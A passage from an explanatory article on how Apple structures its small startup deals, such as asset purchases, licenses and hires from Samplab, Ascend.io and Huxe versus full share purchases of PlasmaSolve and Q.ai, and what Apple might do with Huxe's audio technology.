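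An asset purchase leaves the selling company in existence, as Apple's deal with Samplab shows. The Swiss startup made software for changing single notes in a finished recording, even when several sound at once. Apple bought selected assets and hired staff, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Acquires Samplab's AI Audio App* (2026). Samplab then changed its name to Quitten GmbH, and its two founders still own it, according to Rechsteiner's *Apple übernimmt «Ascend.io» und Schweizer KI-Audio-Startup «Samplab»* (2026). Samplab's old web address now leads to Apple's website. The published terms of Apple's deal with Huxe do not include any transfer of such assets.

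Apple's deal with Ascend.io is the closest recent match for its deal with Huxe. *Apple acquires Sean Knapp's Ascend.io* (Evans, 2026) quotes the entry on the Commission's list, under which Apple may hire certain employees, receives a non-exclusive license and will "be assigned certain patents". These terms do not include buying the company, although the headline says Apple acquired it. Ascend.io made software that automatically collected and prepared large amounts of data. It told visitors to its website that it was "winding down operations as we prepare for our next great adventure", which sounds a lot like Huxe's farewell.

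Apple did not buy the company itself in ten of the twelve startup deals whose form is reasonably clear. ip fray noted the same pattern in May, writing that several of Apple's disclosures combined selective hiring, licenses and transfers of particular assets. The twelve include only deals that journalists chose to write about, so the record is incomplete, but they make it likely that Apple prefers to take only the parts of a small startup that it wants.

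Apple also bought all the shares of PlasmaSolve, a Czech materials science company, and nothing suggests that the price was close to Q.ai's. The Huxe and Q.ai deals therefore don't show that Apple buys whole companies only when it is prepared to spend billions. Apple may have had tax, employment or contractual reasons to buy PlasmaSolve's shares.

Q.ai was unusual mainly for its price. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said on a 2025 earnings call that the company had made about seven acquisitions that year, all "small in nature", according to Notebookcheck's *Apple's smaller acquisitions could shape faster and more private AI*. CTech wrote that Apple's deals typically cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that only two before Q.ai had reached a billion. "Hundreds of millions" is probably too high for a typical deal, since the cheapest ones rarely have a published price. Apple probably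 didn't pay that much, for example, for selected assets and the only employee of invrs.io.

### What Apple might do with Huxe's technology

Apple has not confirmed any of the uses that journalists have suggested for Huxe's technology, so all of them are speculation.

Scott's guess about the Podcasts app has a precedent. In 2020, Bloomberg reported that Apple had bought Scout FM, an app that put together podcast stations on different subjects. Huxe's live stations were similar, except that AI generated the audio. Apple has therefore been interested in this kind of listening for years, which makes Scott's guess more believable but does not confirm it.

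A practical argument supports Bergmann's suggestion of Siri. Huxe had to ask users to connect their email and calendars, while many iPhone owners already keep both in Apple's own apps. A spoken morning briefing would be an obvious feature for an assistant with that access.

Rechsteiner's later article raised a third possibility, that Huxe, Samplab, Color.io and the video-effects maker MotionVFX could all strengthen Apple Creator Studio, a subscription to Apple's creative apps. This fits Samplab well, because Apple's music program Logic Pro already has related features, but it fits Huxe less well, because Huxe made its app for listening to audio rather than editing it.

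Apple has not announced a product based on Q.ai either, despite the far higher reported price. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Buys Israeli AI Startup That Interprets Facial Movements* (2026) suggested the technology could improve Apple's audio products and Siri. That guess has better support than the ones about Huxe, because Q.ai's patents describe wearable devices and its staff were due to join the hardware division. But any product could take years to appear. Apple introduced Face ID in 2017, four years after it bought PrimeSense.

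CTech doubts that Apple would publicly acknowledge using Q.ai's technology. Huxe's contribution would be even harder to recognize. If Apple released a spoken daily briefing next year, it could have come from former Huxe employees, the licensed code, or Apple engineers who worked with neither.
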